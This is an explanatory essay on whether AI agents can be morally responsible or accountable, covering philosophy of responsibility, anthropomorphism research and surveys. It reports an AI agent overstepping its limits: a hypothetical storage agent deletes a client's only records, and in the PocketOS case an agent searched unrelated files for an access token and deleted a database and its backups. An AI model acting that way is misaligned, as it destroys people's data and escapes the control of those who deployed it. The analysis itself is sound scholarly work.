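# Moral agency, personification and accountability in AI systems

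## What accountability requires of the one held to account

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, who may judge that conduct and impose consequences. The party that answers has traditionally been a moral agent, a being that can act on moral reasons and that others can fairly hold responsible for what it does. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not fit this description well. They now plan and carry out tasks with little supervision and write about their own conduct in the first person. Many people personify them, speaking of them and treating them as if they were persons with a mind and a character. Yet most philosophers deny that current computers are moral agents in any sense that would make them morally responsible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, last revised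 2023).

The mismatch matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses at least some of the means itself. An employee tells it to free up storage space. It looks for large folders, picks one, deletes it and reports that the job is done. The folder held the only copy of a client's records. When the employee asks what happened, the system writes that it made a serious error, that it should have checked before deleting anything, and that it is deeply sorry.

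Somebody owes the client an answer. Working out who takes some care with words that everyday speech runs together.

### An actor and a forum

A definition of accountability from the study of government has shaped much of the writing on algorithms. The political scientist Mark Bovens wanted to know whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable, but found that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, therefore defined it narrowly. An actor is accountable when it is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be one civil servant or a whole agency, and the forum can be a minister, a court, a parliament or a journalist.

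Each part of Bovens's definition of accountability excludes something. An agency that posts its files online is transparent, but no particular forum is examining it. An agency that consults the public before acting is doing something useful, but it has no conduct yet to justify. An official who answers questions but faces no possible consequences is only providing information. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. He avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot punish anybody may still win redress for a citizen, and because forums sometimes reward the people they examine.

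Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, read Bovens as leaving four questions open: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The person held accountable need not have caused the damage. An organisation or a law may choose a corporate officer because that person has the money, can explain what happened, or sits at the right level of the hierarchy.

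Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, adds the standard by which the forum judges. He also says that accountability works only if the parties roughly agree on the terms and the one called on is *able* to give an account on those terms. With an AI system, it is far from obvious that either condition is met.

### Answering for a wrong, and answering to whoever gave you the job

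A neighbour who makes too much noise and an employee who turns in poor work both have some answering to do, but of different kinds. Lechterman uses the pair to illustrate a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In Waldron's *Accountability* (2014), "forensic" accountability is a person's liability to have a tribunal, formal or informal, assess his actions against an established norm. "Agent" accountability is the duty that someone who acts on another's behalf owes to that other person, the principal. Waldron's example is an estate agent buying a house for a client. ("Agent" here is the old legal word and has nothing to do with software.)

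The noisy neighbour is held to rules that existed before the party started, whereas the house buyer decides for herself what counts as good work. She can demand an account from the man she hired even if she trusts him completely and has no thought of firing him. He must give it in a form she can understand, if possible, and may not tell her to piece it together from the paperwork. This is a demanding standard for software, because records such as server logs are hard for most people to understand.

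An institution or an AI system can do well on one kind of accountability and badly on the other. Lechterman cites a finding that the World Bank answers well to the governments that authorise it and poorly to the people its decisions affect. The same could happen in the case of the deleted records. The employee, who set the task, might get a full report from the system and be content with it, while the client, who never asked the system to do anything, gets nothing.

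### Whether responsibility has to come first

A person is morally responsible for an act when they are connected to it in a way that makes praise or blame fitting. Causing something is not enough to make a person morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that anyone should blame her.

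On one prominent view, being responsible for something is necessary but not sufficient for being accountable for it. Lechterman gives the example of a victim of long psychological trauma who commits a crime with ill intent. The person is responsible for the crime, but full blame or punishment might be unfair.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology who described four barriers to accountability in computing in the 1990s, relates responsibility and accountability differently. As Lechterman reads her, being responsible for a wrong is enough to make someone accountable, but it isn't necessary. A manager may have to answer for a subordinate, an owner for a dog, and a firm for its machine. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, also allow someone to be accountable for a harm without being directly responsible for it. In all these cases, the accountable party is a human being or an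 organisation. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders would hold the machine itself accountable, though not responsible. Their view depends on a more permissive idea of a moral agent.

Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of the word "accountability". Those who put responsibility first are asking when it is fair to blame someone, while Nissenbaum is asking who has to answer for what happened. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, distinguishes *responsibility practices*, which are everyday praise and blame, from *accountability frameworks*, which are organised systems in which a group or institution uses rules to reward or sanction conduct. It argues that frameworks can bring moral benefits that ordinary blame cannot. For example, a hospital might require the head of a ward to report every medication error, whoever made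 it, without anyone needing to resent her for the errors.

An accountability framework can require a company to answer for its software before anyone has decided whether the software deserves blame. The question of blame still matters, though, because people who have lost something tend to want more than a procedure.

### What blame looks for in a person

Philosophers of responsibility also use "accountability" for one way of being responsible. Gary Watson distinguished it from attributability in 1996, according to the encyclopedia's entry on moral responsibility. An act is *attributable* to someone when it comes from her own values and shows what she stands for. A man who cheats his children at cards, for example, reveals something about himself. *Accountability*, for Watson, begins when other people demand certain conduct and respond adversely if they don't get it, as when the children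 get angry and refuse to play. Watson thought fairness might require milder blame of this sort for a person whose wretched upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for the standard.

David Shoemaker then added a third sense, *answerability*, and argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that a full theory of responsibility needs all three. A review of his later book *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, matches each sense to what it evaluates: attributability concerns character, answerability concerns judgement, and accountability concerns regard for others. Someone can be responsible in one sense and not in another. One of Shoemaker's examples is a mother who cannot stop caring about her son, a serial killer, though she judges him worthless. Her love reflects on who she is, but there is no point in asking her to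 justify it. A manager who hired a bad builder is answerable, since he can say why he picked that builder. A friend who read your diary, knowing that you would mind, is accountable to you.

Angela Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, not one of three. She argues that the mother's unshakeable love for the boy does rest on reasons, which lie in their shared history, since a woman who had given him up at birth would presumably not feel it. She admits, though, that she sees no rational way to settle the disagreement about the mother. Accountability, in her view, is answerability in cases where the person has broken an obligation to somebody.

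Her own test, which is more useful here than the quarrel, is that a person is responsible for something if it makes sense to demand that she justify it. It makes no sense to demand that someone justify their height, so "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for a cause. Someone who asks an AI system "Why did you delete the folder?" could be requesting a cause, as they would if a server had crashed, or the system's reasons. A language model will produce text that reads like reasons in either case, so the reply alone can't show which request made sense.

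All of these theories owe something to P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which starts from ordinary feelings. Strawson observed that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I would resent only the contempt. Likewise, I feel grateful to someone who meant to help me, and much less so to someone whose plans happened to benefit me. Resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and the like are *reactive attitudes*, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show.

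We may stop resenting someone who injured us because he has an excuse or because he is exempt. Excuses such as "He didn't realise" and "he was pushed" change how we see the injury, but leave the man as open to blame as anyone else. "He's only a child" is an exemption, which changes how we see the person himself. We tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards an exempt person, and treat him as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love. We can talk and negotiate with such a person, but in Strawson's view we cannot reason with him.

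Two of Strawson's successors explain how people can direct resentment at the wrong sort of thing, however common the feeling becomes. R. Jay Wallace ties the practice of holding people responsible to norms of fairness, and Watson points out that a moral demand presupposes a listener who can understand it. Both accounts answer a standard worry about this approach, that it seems to put a community's habits of blame beyond criticism. If responsibility were just whatever our resentment tracks, a society could make its software responsible by coming to resent it, which seems too easy.

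### Moral agents, moral patients, legal persons and AI agents

A moral agent must be able to do wrong. People do not blame a newborn baby, but a newborn can be wronged, which is enough to make it a *moral patient*. A *legal person* is an entity that the law allows to hold rights and duties and to sue or be sued. A company is a legal person and can owe damages without feeling remorse. Having one of these statuses does not automatically confer another, and calling a piece of software an "AI agent" does not confer any of them.

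What that last label does convey is a matter of degree. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four features that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
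- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if built or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead.

Chan and colleagues compare two ways of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest. The storage agent also scores fairly high on agency. The employee gave it a goal but no method, no person intervened between its decision and the deletion, and free space is easy to measure. Its planning was probably modest. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. A factory robot can run for a long time without an operator and still lack agency in their sense, because its actions affect only the product in front of it.

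Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build and run these systems. Chan and colleagues share this concern but draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that if we rule out in advance that software can have agency, we won't notice when we are giving up our own. They say that their paper is not about moral agency or consciousness, and that attributing agency to a system "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans onto that system". They compare the situation to that of employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

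### Who could answer for the deleted records

An account is the easiest part of accountability to get from an AI system, because the system can list the commands it ran and answer questions for as long as the client asks them. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, think software could take a real part in such exchanges, and they illustrate this with an invented earthquake relief mission. A delivery robot arrives hours late after meeting a hazard missing from its map. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and sends the supplies by drone.

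That is a good account, and it led to an improvement. But it is an account of a rule that somebody else wrote, and the consequence was a rewrite of that rule. The storage agent could give a similar account, provided that its explanation matches what actually caused the deletion. For the rest of the explanation, the client would need people from the developer that built the system and the company that deployed it with permission to delete files and no backup.

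Blame is harder to assign. The encyclopedia's entry on computing lists three conditions that most analyses share: the person contributed causally to the outcome, could have considered the consequences, and acted freely. The employee helped to cause the loss but may have had no idea that client files were at risk, which would be an excuse in Strawson's sense. Whoever granted the permissions has a weaker excuse. The system clearly contributed to the loss, since it picked the folder, but if most philosophers are right, it is exempt, like the child.

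Strawson wrote that to ask forgiveness is partly to admit that one's action displayed an attitude others might properly resent, and partly to renounce that attitude. The system's apology has the form of such an admission, but it is uncertain whether any attitude lay behind the deletion.

The agent owns nothing, so it cannot pay compensation. The company is a legal person with a bank account, and the developer may be liable as well. Drawing on work on public services, Cranefield and Oren list four remedies that a wronged party might want: putting the harm right, sanctions, compensation, and a guarantee that it won't happen again. The agent might help to restore the files if a copy turns up, and an engineer can change how it behaves next time. Compensation has to come from someone else, and it is hard to say what would count as a sanction for something that may have nothing to lose.

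People developed the concept of accountability for one another, as beings who can understand a reproach and care about the consequences they face. But AI systems increasingly look like the party that should answer for an action, because they choose how to carry it out, describe what they did and apologize.

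## How AI systems come to be treated as persons

An AI system looks like somebody who could answer for its actions partly because treating it as somebody is often the best way to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this strategy the *intentional stance*. We assume that a thing has beliefs and goals, and expect it to do whatever makes sense given them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) retells his example of a chess program. An opponent could in principle predict the program's next move by working through its code, but it is far easier to assume that the program "wants" to protect its queen and "believes" that a bishop is under threat.

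The stance becomes more useful as a system gets better at its task. A weak chess program may leave its queen undefended, so assuming that it "wants" to keep the queen doesn't help us much in predicting its next move. A strong program will usually find a way to save its queen, so we can expect it to do so even if we don't know how.

People are also more likely to treat an AI system as a person when it works independently. An employee who types every command knows roughly what the computer will do. If she only tells an agent to free up storage space, as in the case of the deleted records, she knows only the goal beforehand and has to predict the agent's actions from it. After the agent has worked unsupervised for an afternoon, she has a lot to explain, and an explanation such as "It was looking for large folders" is more useful than anything she could say about the arithmetic inside the model.

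People can take the intentional stance towards a system without holding any view about what it is like inside. For example, they take it towards chess programs without feeling sorry for the programs when they lose. The stance can therefore explain why an engineer says that an agent "tried" to fix a bug, but not why somebody thanks the agent or feels guilty about switching it off.

### Why the nearest model is a human being

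In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a psychological theory of anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that aren't human. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory as saying that we know more about humans than about anything else, so when we have to guess how an unfamiliar thing works, that knowledge comes to mind first and skews the guess.

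Two motives strengthen the habit of personification. We want to explain what other agents do, and we want company. Seeing a baffling thing as a sort of person relieves some of the discomfort of not understanding it, and a system that acts in ways nobody specified leaves us a lot to explain. In one experiment that Akbulut and colleagues cite, researchers made people more aware of their loneliness, and those people saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human-like.

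People need a cue to start treating something as a person, but a slight one can be enough. The psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving triangles and circles, and viewers described a chase, a fight and an escape. Justin Barrett, who studies the origins of religion, explains this tendency in evolutionary terms, arguing that mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator is much less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. His explanation is plausible but hard to test.

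Knowing that a computer is a machine doesn't stop people from treating it like a person. In 1994, Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber reported that people followed norms of politeness with computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, despite knowing they were machines.

### Planning and feeling

People who personify a thing may credit it with some mental capacities but not others. The psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to judge the mental abilities of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers fell along two dimensions. The researchers called one *agency*, which covers abilities such as making plans and carrying them out, and the other *experience*, which covers sensations and emotions such as pain and fear. Participants placed the robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, but about level with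 a dead person on experience.

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), who report those results in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, applied the same idea to real AI products. They had 975 people in the United States rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, such as a rock, an ant and a corporation. Each participant saw half of the 26, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each, and rated them from 0 to 100 on agency, experience, moral agency and moral patiency (the capacity to be wronged).

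| Average rating | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 22 | Cicero, 39 | 94 |
| Experience | Roomba, 5 | Jennie, 17 | 97 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car, 55 | 94 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18 | Jennie, 36 | 95 |

Cicero is Meta's program for playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Jennie, a robotic puppy for people who need comfort, ranked last for agency and first for experience. Independence also seems to have mattered, since participants credited AgentGPT, which was described as carrying out tasks autonomously, with somewhat more agency than ChatGPT. But they rated ChatGPT no higher than the rock for pleasure and pain. Intelligence and independence appear to raise people's estimates of how well a system plans, while their estimates of what it feels stay near the minimum.

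Participants rated the self-driving car's moral agency about level with a chimpanzee's, and ChatGPT's about level with a cat's. Wysa, a mental-health chatbot with a cartoon penguin avatar, scored higher than the cat. All of the AI systems scored far below a corporation.

Cicero scored much lower on this measure than its planning score would suggest, perhaps because a car can kill people, while Cicero can only betray them in a board game. Part of the problem is the measure itself, which averages two ratings: how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Someone could rate a car highly on the first question because hitting a pedestrian is terrible, whoever is at fault.

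Still, the more agency or experience participants saw in an AI system, the more moral agency they tended to ascribe to it, and the two effects were similar in size. People may therefore be more inclined to blame an AI system that seems to have feelings, as well as to sympathize with it.

### A voice learned from people

Chatbots and most current AI agents run on large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. People wrote most of that text, and they often wrote about what they wanted, feared and regretted. Akbulut and colleagues contrast this with older voice assistants such as Siri, whose playful remarks designers wrote by hand. A language model picks up human-sounding habits in training, whether or not anyone intended it to. The storage agent may have apologized because, in the text it learned from, people tend to apologize when they report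 that they have destroyed somebody's files.

Descartes thought that using words aptly in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought. For centuries this was a safe rule of thumb, because no machine could use words that way. Language models have at least made it useless as a shortcut. Freire and colleagues coin the term *linguistic pareidolia* for seeing a mind in sentences that resemble the ones minds produce, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, which is a form of pareidolia.

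The tendency to personify AI systems is older than language models. In the 1960s, some users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, credited it with understanding and empathy. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with a modern model. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only strengthen the same illusion. They prefer Murray Shanahan and colleagues' proposal to treat a model's dialogue as role-play, which lets us describe the character a model plays without assuming that anyone is behind it.

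Developers deliberately add other cues, such as a name, a voice, or a chat-window icon that suggests somebody is typing. Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, also list the word "I", turn-taking, and follow-up questions about what the user just wrote. Memory can also make users feel known, as when a chatbot brings up last week's conversation.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, April 2026) separates some of these cues experimentally. In the study, 115 people, mostly students, chatted with a Google model about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of them, the researchers instructed the model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by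 1.3 points on a seven-point scale. Competence had no significant effect on human-likeness, but it raised trust by 2.3 points, several times as much as warmth did.

That result fits poorly with the simple idea that smarter machines seem more like people. This part of the study had only 58 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect of competence, and giving a good answer about biology is very different from running a project for a day. But the result fits the pattern in Ladak and colleagues' ratings. Ability makes people rely on a system and credit it with plans, while friendliness makes it seem human. Freire and colleagues describe another study with a similar split, in which people who attributed more knowledge and reasoning to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice, and those who attributed more feeling to it were slightly less likely to.

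A capable agent that also chats pleasantly and apologizes for its mistakes has both.

### Characters and colleagues

Some developers write down the character they want their AI to have. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models, published *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out its "vision for Claude's character". The document lists "several Claude models" among its authors, and its main intended reader is Claude. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom", which it acknowledges are "normally reserved for humans". According to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), people inside the company used to call it the "soul" doc.

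This sort of personification is unusual because it can change the thing it describes, whereas calling a ship "she" does nothing to the ship. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, and Askell and colleagues write that its content directly shapes what Claude does. A passage about Claude's wisdom is therefore partly a specification, and to the extent that the training works, the model will behave more like the character described. The character then becomes real as a pattern of behaviour, so thinking about the character helps people predict the model more accurately. Anthropic leaves open the separate question of whether there is anything it feels like to be Claude. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the company entertains the idea that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status".

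OpenAI has acknowledged that its chatbot's human-like voice could lead some users to become attached to the chatbot. Freire and colleagues report that during early tests of GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI's researchers noticed users telling the model things like "This is our last day together".

Business writers favour the word "teammate" for AI agents. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, a November 2025 report by BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review, compares them to "autonomous teammates". Of the executives surveyed, 76% view agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. The survey covered 2,102 executives across 116 countries, according to the press release, *Agentic AI Blurs Line Between Tool and Teammate*. Fortune (2025), drawing on the same research, told business leaders to prepare for organisations in which entire portions of the workforce are "synthetic".

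An executive can choose the word "coworker" for software because it takes assignments and hands in work, without thinking it has a mind or being willing to let it sign a contract. In September 2026, 72% of a panel of experts surveyed by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. That view is compatible with calling the software a coworker, since people can work with something as they would with a colleague and still want a human being to answer for it. The panel's answer is a forecast, not a count of actual failures.

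### What people say about AI minds

Few people say outright that today's AI systems can feel. Ladak and colleagues cite a nationally representative American survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and others from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) project. The survey defined sentience as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences. In it, 10% of people believed that ChatGPT was sentient, and 20% believed that at least some existing AI system was.

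In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience, meaning that they could perceive or feel things from their own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median answer was 1% among the researchers and 5% among the public. The averages were much higher, at 12% and 16%, because a minority gave high probabilities. For 2100, the medians rose to 70% and 60%.

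One of their findings suggests that as AI systems become more capable, people might eventually change their beliefs about whether these systems have feelings. Most members of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. No more than half of the AI researchers thought so about any task on the list. As AI systems take on more of this work, anyone who believes it requires subjective experience will have to give up that belief or accept that the software has such experience.

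Dreksler and colleagues also asked how people would treat an AI system if they were confident that it had subjective experience. A strong majority of both groups agreed that it should be held accountable for its actions, but support was weakest for giving it civil and political rights, such as the vote.

*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) notes that people are more open to AI sentience when asked about it in the abstract than when asked about a concrete scenario. It also notes that moral concern can arise without a belief in sentience. For example, some people get upset at videos of someone hitting a robot, though they may not think the robot is in pain.

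People's behaviour towards chatbots is no easier to interpret. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from an online forum for users of Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users behaved as though the chatbot had needs they were obliged to meet, and occasionally put those needs before their own. The posts do not show how common this is, because users chose whether to write about it. Maeda and Quan-Haase warn against assuming that such users are deluded. Someone may address a chatbot as a person out of habit, for fun, or because they are absorbed in the exchange, as a reader is in a novel.

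Researchers can't tell which of these attitudes people hold from an agency score of 40 out of 100 or a transcript full of thank-yous. Even if many people sincerely believed that a system had a mind, that wouldn't show whether it did. Many people saw fear in the triangles in Heider and Simmel's film, although the triangles felt nothing.

### "His AI agent did"

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Aquino (2026) opens an IBM article, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, by saying that the founder, Jeremy Crane, deleted the database by accident, then corrects this: "Or, more precisely, his AI agent did." The agent had run into mismatched login credentials during a routine task. In Crane's words, it "went looking for" an access token, which works like a password, and found one in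 an unrelated file.

"Went looking for" is a good description because an engineer can learn from it that an agent blocked in one place may search for a way round, and that she should check what it could find. An account of the model's calculations would be useless for this, even if somebody could produce one. Chan and colleagues' warning against ruling out agency in software applies here too, because a company that thinks of its agent as a kind of text editor probably won't worry about passwords left where the agent could find them.

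The correction from "Crane" to "his AI agent" is more doubtful. It identifies more precisely which process issued the command, but gives less information about how the command could succeed. Somebody stored the token in that file, and somebody set up the system so that one deletion could also delete the backups. Freire and colleagues object to phrases like "the AI decided" because such phrases obscure the choices of the people who developed, deployed and operated the system. Petersen and Almor compared descriptions of AI systems as agents and as instruments, and found that the wording can also influence whom people hold responsible.

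Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that calling a model's intermediate text its "reasoning" has led even experts to overestimate what models can do. They would call it "intermediate computations". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, also recommends plainer wording. Instead of writing that a system "knows the answer", one might write that its output contains the answer.

Wording that avoids personification also has drawbacks. Some critics of personification compare a language model to a library, which suggests that it only returns what people have put in, although it can also recombine and transform that material. The PocketOS deletion would also be hard to describe usefully without verbs like "search" and "choose". Freire and colleagues accept mental words as shorthand, provided that writers make clear how much they mean by them.

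An account can describe what the agent did and also name the people involved. Crane's company gave a routine task to a coding agent made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent hit an obstacle, searched other files for a credential, and found one that someone had left there. It used the credential to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider, which also deleted the backups. This account is longer than "his AI agent did", but it gives Crane's customers several people to question.

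## The standard criteria for moral agency, applied to AI systems

The people who stored the token and set up the backups could be to blame for the PocketOS deletion. Whether the AI agent could also be to blame depends on what moral agency requires. On the *standard view*, a moral agent needs mental capacities such as intention, understanding and free choice, and many philosophers who hold this view also require consciousness.

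Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), list capacities that philosophers have proposed as requirements for responsibility, including belief, desire, self-control, empathy, moral reasoning and social commitment. They don't claim that every one is necessary. They also observe that philosophers tend to pick a capacity that robots lack and say that responsibility requires it, and that roboticists then promise to build it into the next robot.

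Later AI models are more likely to meet some criteria for moral agency than others. A later model may know far more about what it is doing, but engineers will still have designed it.

### An intention behind the act

Can a computer *do* anything, in the sense that matters for morality? Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), answers with an account of action from philosophy, on which a piece of behaviour is an action if it meets five conditions:

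1. The agent has an internal mental state, made up of beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving an arm.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone or something that it can harm or help.

Johnson thinks that computers meet the last four conditions fairly easily. The storage agent issued a command, something inside it caused the command, a folder disappeared, and a client was worse off. The first condition is harder to meet, especially the requirement of intending to act. In her example, John and Jack both think that Mary is about to do something terrible, both want to stop her, and both can see a gun. John shoots and Jack doesn't. Since their beliefs and desires match, only John's intending to act explains the difference, and Johnson traces that intending to his freedom.

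The storage agent may have written a plan, such as "remove the largest folder", before deleting anything. The plan helped cause the deletion and explains why the agent deleted this folder and not the others. Johnson would call it an intention only as a figure of speech.

Johnson doesn't regard software as morally neutral, though. When a child steps on a landmine years after a war, neither the designers nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson says the same about a program that breaks into computers and learns better methods as it goes. If its designer and user can't foresee what it will do, they have taken a risk, and the program isn't separately to blame. She calls computers "moral entities" that act together with the people who make and use them. Brey (2014) has a similar category of "moral factors", which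 includes animals and organisations as well as artifacts.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives reasons to doubt that the first condition is so hard to meet. Most popular theories describe beliefs and desires by what they do, which is to represent how things are, combine with one another and produce behaviour. An intention may be little more than a plan that guides the choice of means. Semler is describing a possible machine and does not claim that current ones qualify, but the storage agent's plan already functions largely in this way. Johnson can reply that a plan is an intention only if it comes from the agent's freedom, but her conclusion would then rest on a different criterion.

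### Free choice, and control without it

Incompatibilists hold that nobody acts freely if earlier causes settle what they will do. Johnson takes a similar view. She thinks morality makes sense only because human behaviour isn't wholly determined, and admits that this makes it somewhat mysterious. Some computer systems may not be determined either, but she says we can't know whether they are undetermined in the way we are. This uncertainty is a fair reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents on their own, but it doesn't support her conclusion that they never can be.

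The storage agent is a poor candidate for this kind of freedom. The variety in a language model's output usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a formula whose results only look random. An engineer could replace it with a truly random source, such as radioactive decay, but while this would make the agent unpredictable in principle, it would not make the deletion any more the agent's own choice.

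Compatibilists think that people can act freely even if everything they do has causes. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked out an influential version in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In their view, a responsible person need not have been able to do otherwise. A man who votes as he likes is responsible for his vote even if, unknown to him, a device in his brain would have forced the same vote if he had wavered. Responsibility depends on the process that actually produced the act, which must be responsive to reasons and the person's own.

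Responsiveness has two parts. The process must recognize good reasons for acting differently, some of them moral, across a range of imagined situations and in a pattern an observer can understand. The person must also act on such a reason in at least one of those situations. Fischer and Ravizza make the second requirement weaker because people who see what they ought to do but fail to do it are still responsible.

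This part of the theory is easier to test on software than on people, because an engineer can restore an agent to its state a minute before the deletion and change one fact. She might add a note to the folder saying that it holds the only copy of a client's records, or tell the agent that a backup exists. If the agent keeps the folder in the first case, clears it in the second, and behaves as sensibly across many other variations, it is responding to reasons as far as anyone can tell from its behaviour.

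Fischer and Ravizza assume that someone who can act on one good reason could have acted on any other. This is plausible for people, whose understanding of a reason doesn't depend much on its wording, but it may not hold for AI models. A model might keep a folder labelled "only copy" and delete one labelled "no duplicates", though both labels give the same reason to keep the folder. A single success would then show little about whether the model could act on other reasons.

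Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, would reject the whole test. When a robot offers to carry someone's heavy groceries, she argues, the person's aching arms only trigger an instruction and are not a *reason* for the robot. She also writes that you can programme an algorithm but not persuade it. That contrast has blurred since 2021, because people now change an AI agent's conduct by typing a reason into it, and some models refuse tasks on moral grounds. But her main point doesn't depend on the contrast, since a typed reason could still work as a trigger.

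Semler tries to explain what else recognising a reason could involve. Suppose Aleks can walk home by a short route that would injure a bystander or by a longer one that would hurt nobody. To recognise the reason against the short route, he has to notice the possible injury, count it against that route, and change his plans. Semler thinks an entity that does all this has responded to a moral reason, whether or not it felt anything. If that is right, the storage agent can at least partly meet the demand for responsiveness.

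Ownership is harder to establish. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, people make the process behind their actions their own by coming to see themselves, on good evidence, as the source of what they do and as fair targets of resentment or gratitude. When the storage agent says "I made a serious error", it sounds as if it sees itself this way, but it may only have picked up the phrase from human text.

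### Sampling and choosing

Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that systems like the storage agent own nothing they write or do. He applies this to *transformer-based* systems, which use the architecture behind most large language models. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Only something that can make commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To make commitments, it needs *intrinsic intentionality* and the capacity to treat its actions as its own.
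3. Agency of this sort is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither of the things that commitment requires.
5. So they are not fit subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first premise by comparing a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver has committed himself to a course of action, and others can ask him to defend it or take it back.

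Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean being about something. If I think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, I am mistaken, because the thought means something to me. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is faulty rather than mistaken. Its reading is about the temperature because people interpret it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. Keshet says the output of language models also has derived intentionality.

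The sampling in his title happens each time a model produces a token, which is a word or part of a word. The model gives every possible next token a score, $z_i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the model favours the top-scoring tokens. Suppose the storage agent's next word has a 70% chance of being "delete", a 20% chance of being "list" and a 10% chance of being "ask". The program then draws one of them at random, with these probabilities. On another run it might draw "ask", and the client would still have the records. Keshet argues that the agent would not have reconsidered on that run, because nothing in the draw weighs the options or endorses the result.

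He is right about that, but it settles less than the title suggests. A developer can turn off the random sampling, so that the program always takes the most probable token. The agent would then delete the same folder every time, and we still wouldn't know whether it had chosen to. Some randomness in a process neither makes the result a choice nor prevents it from being one.

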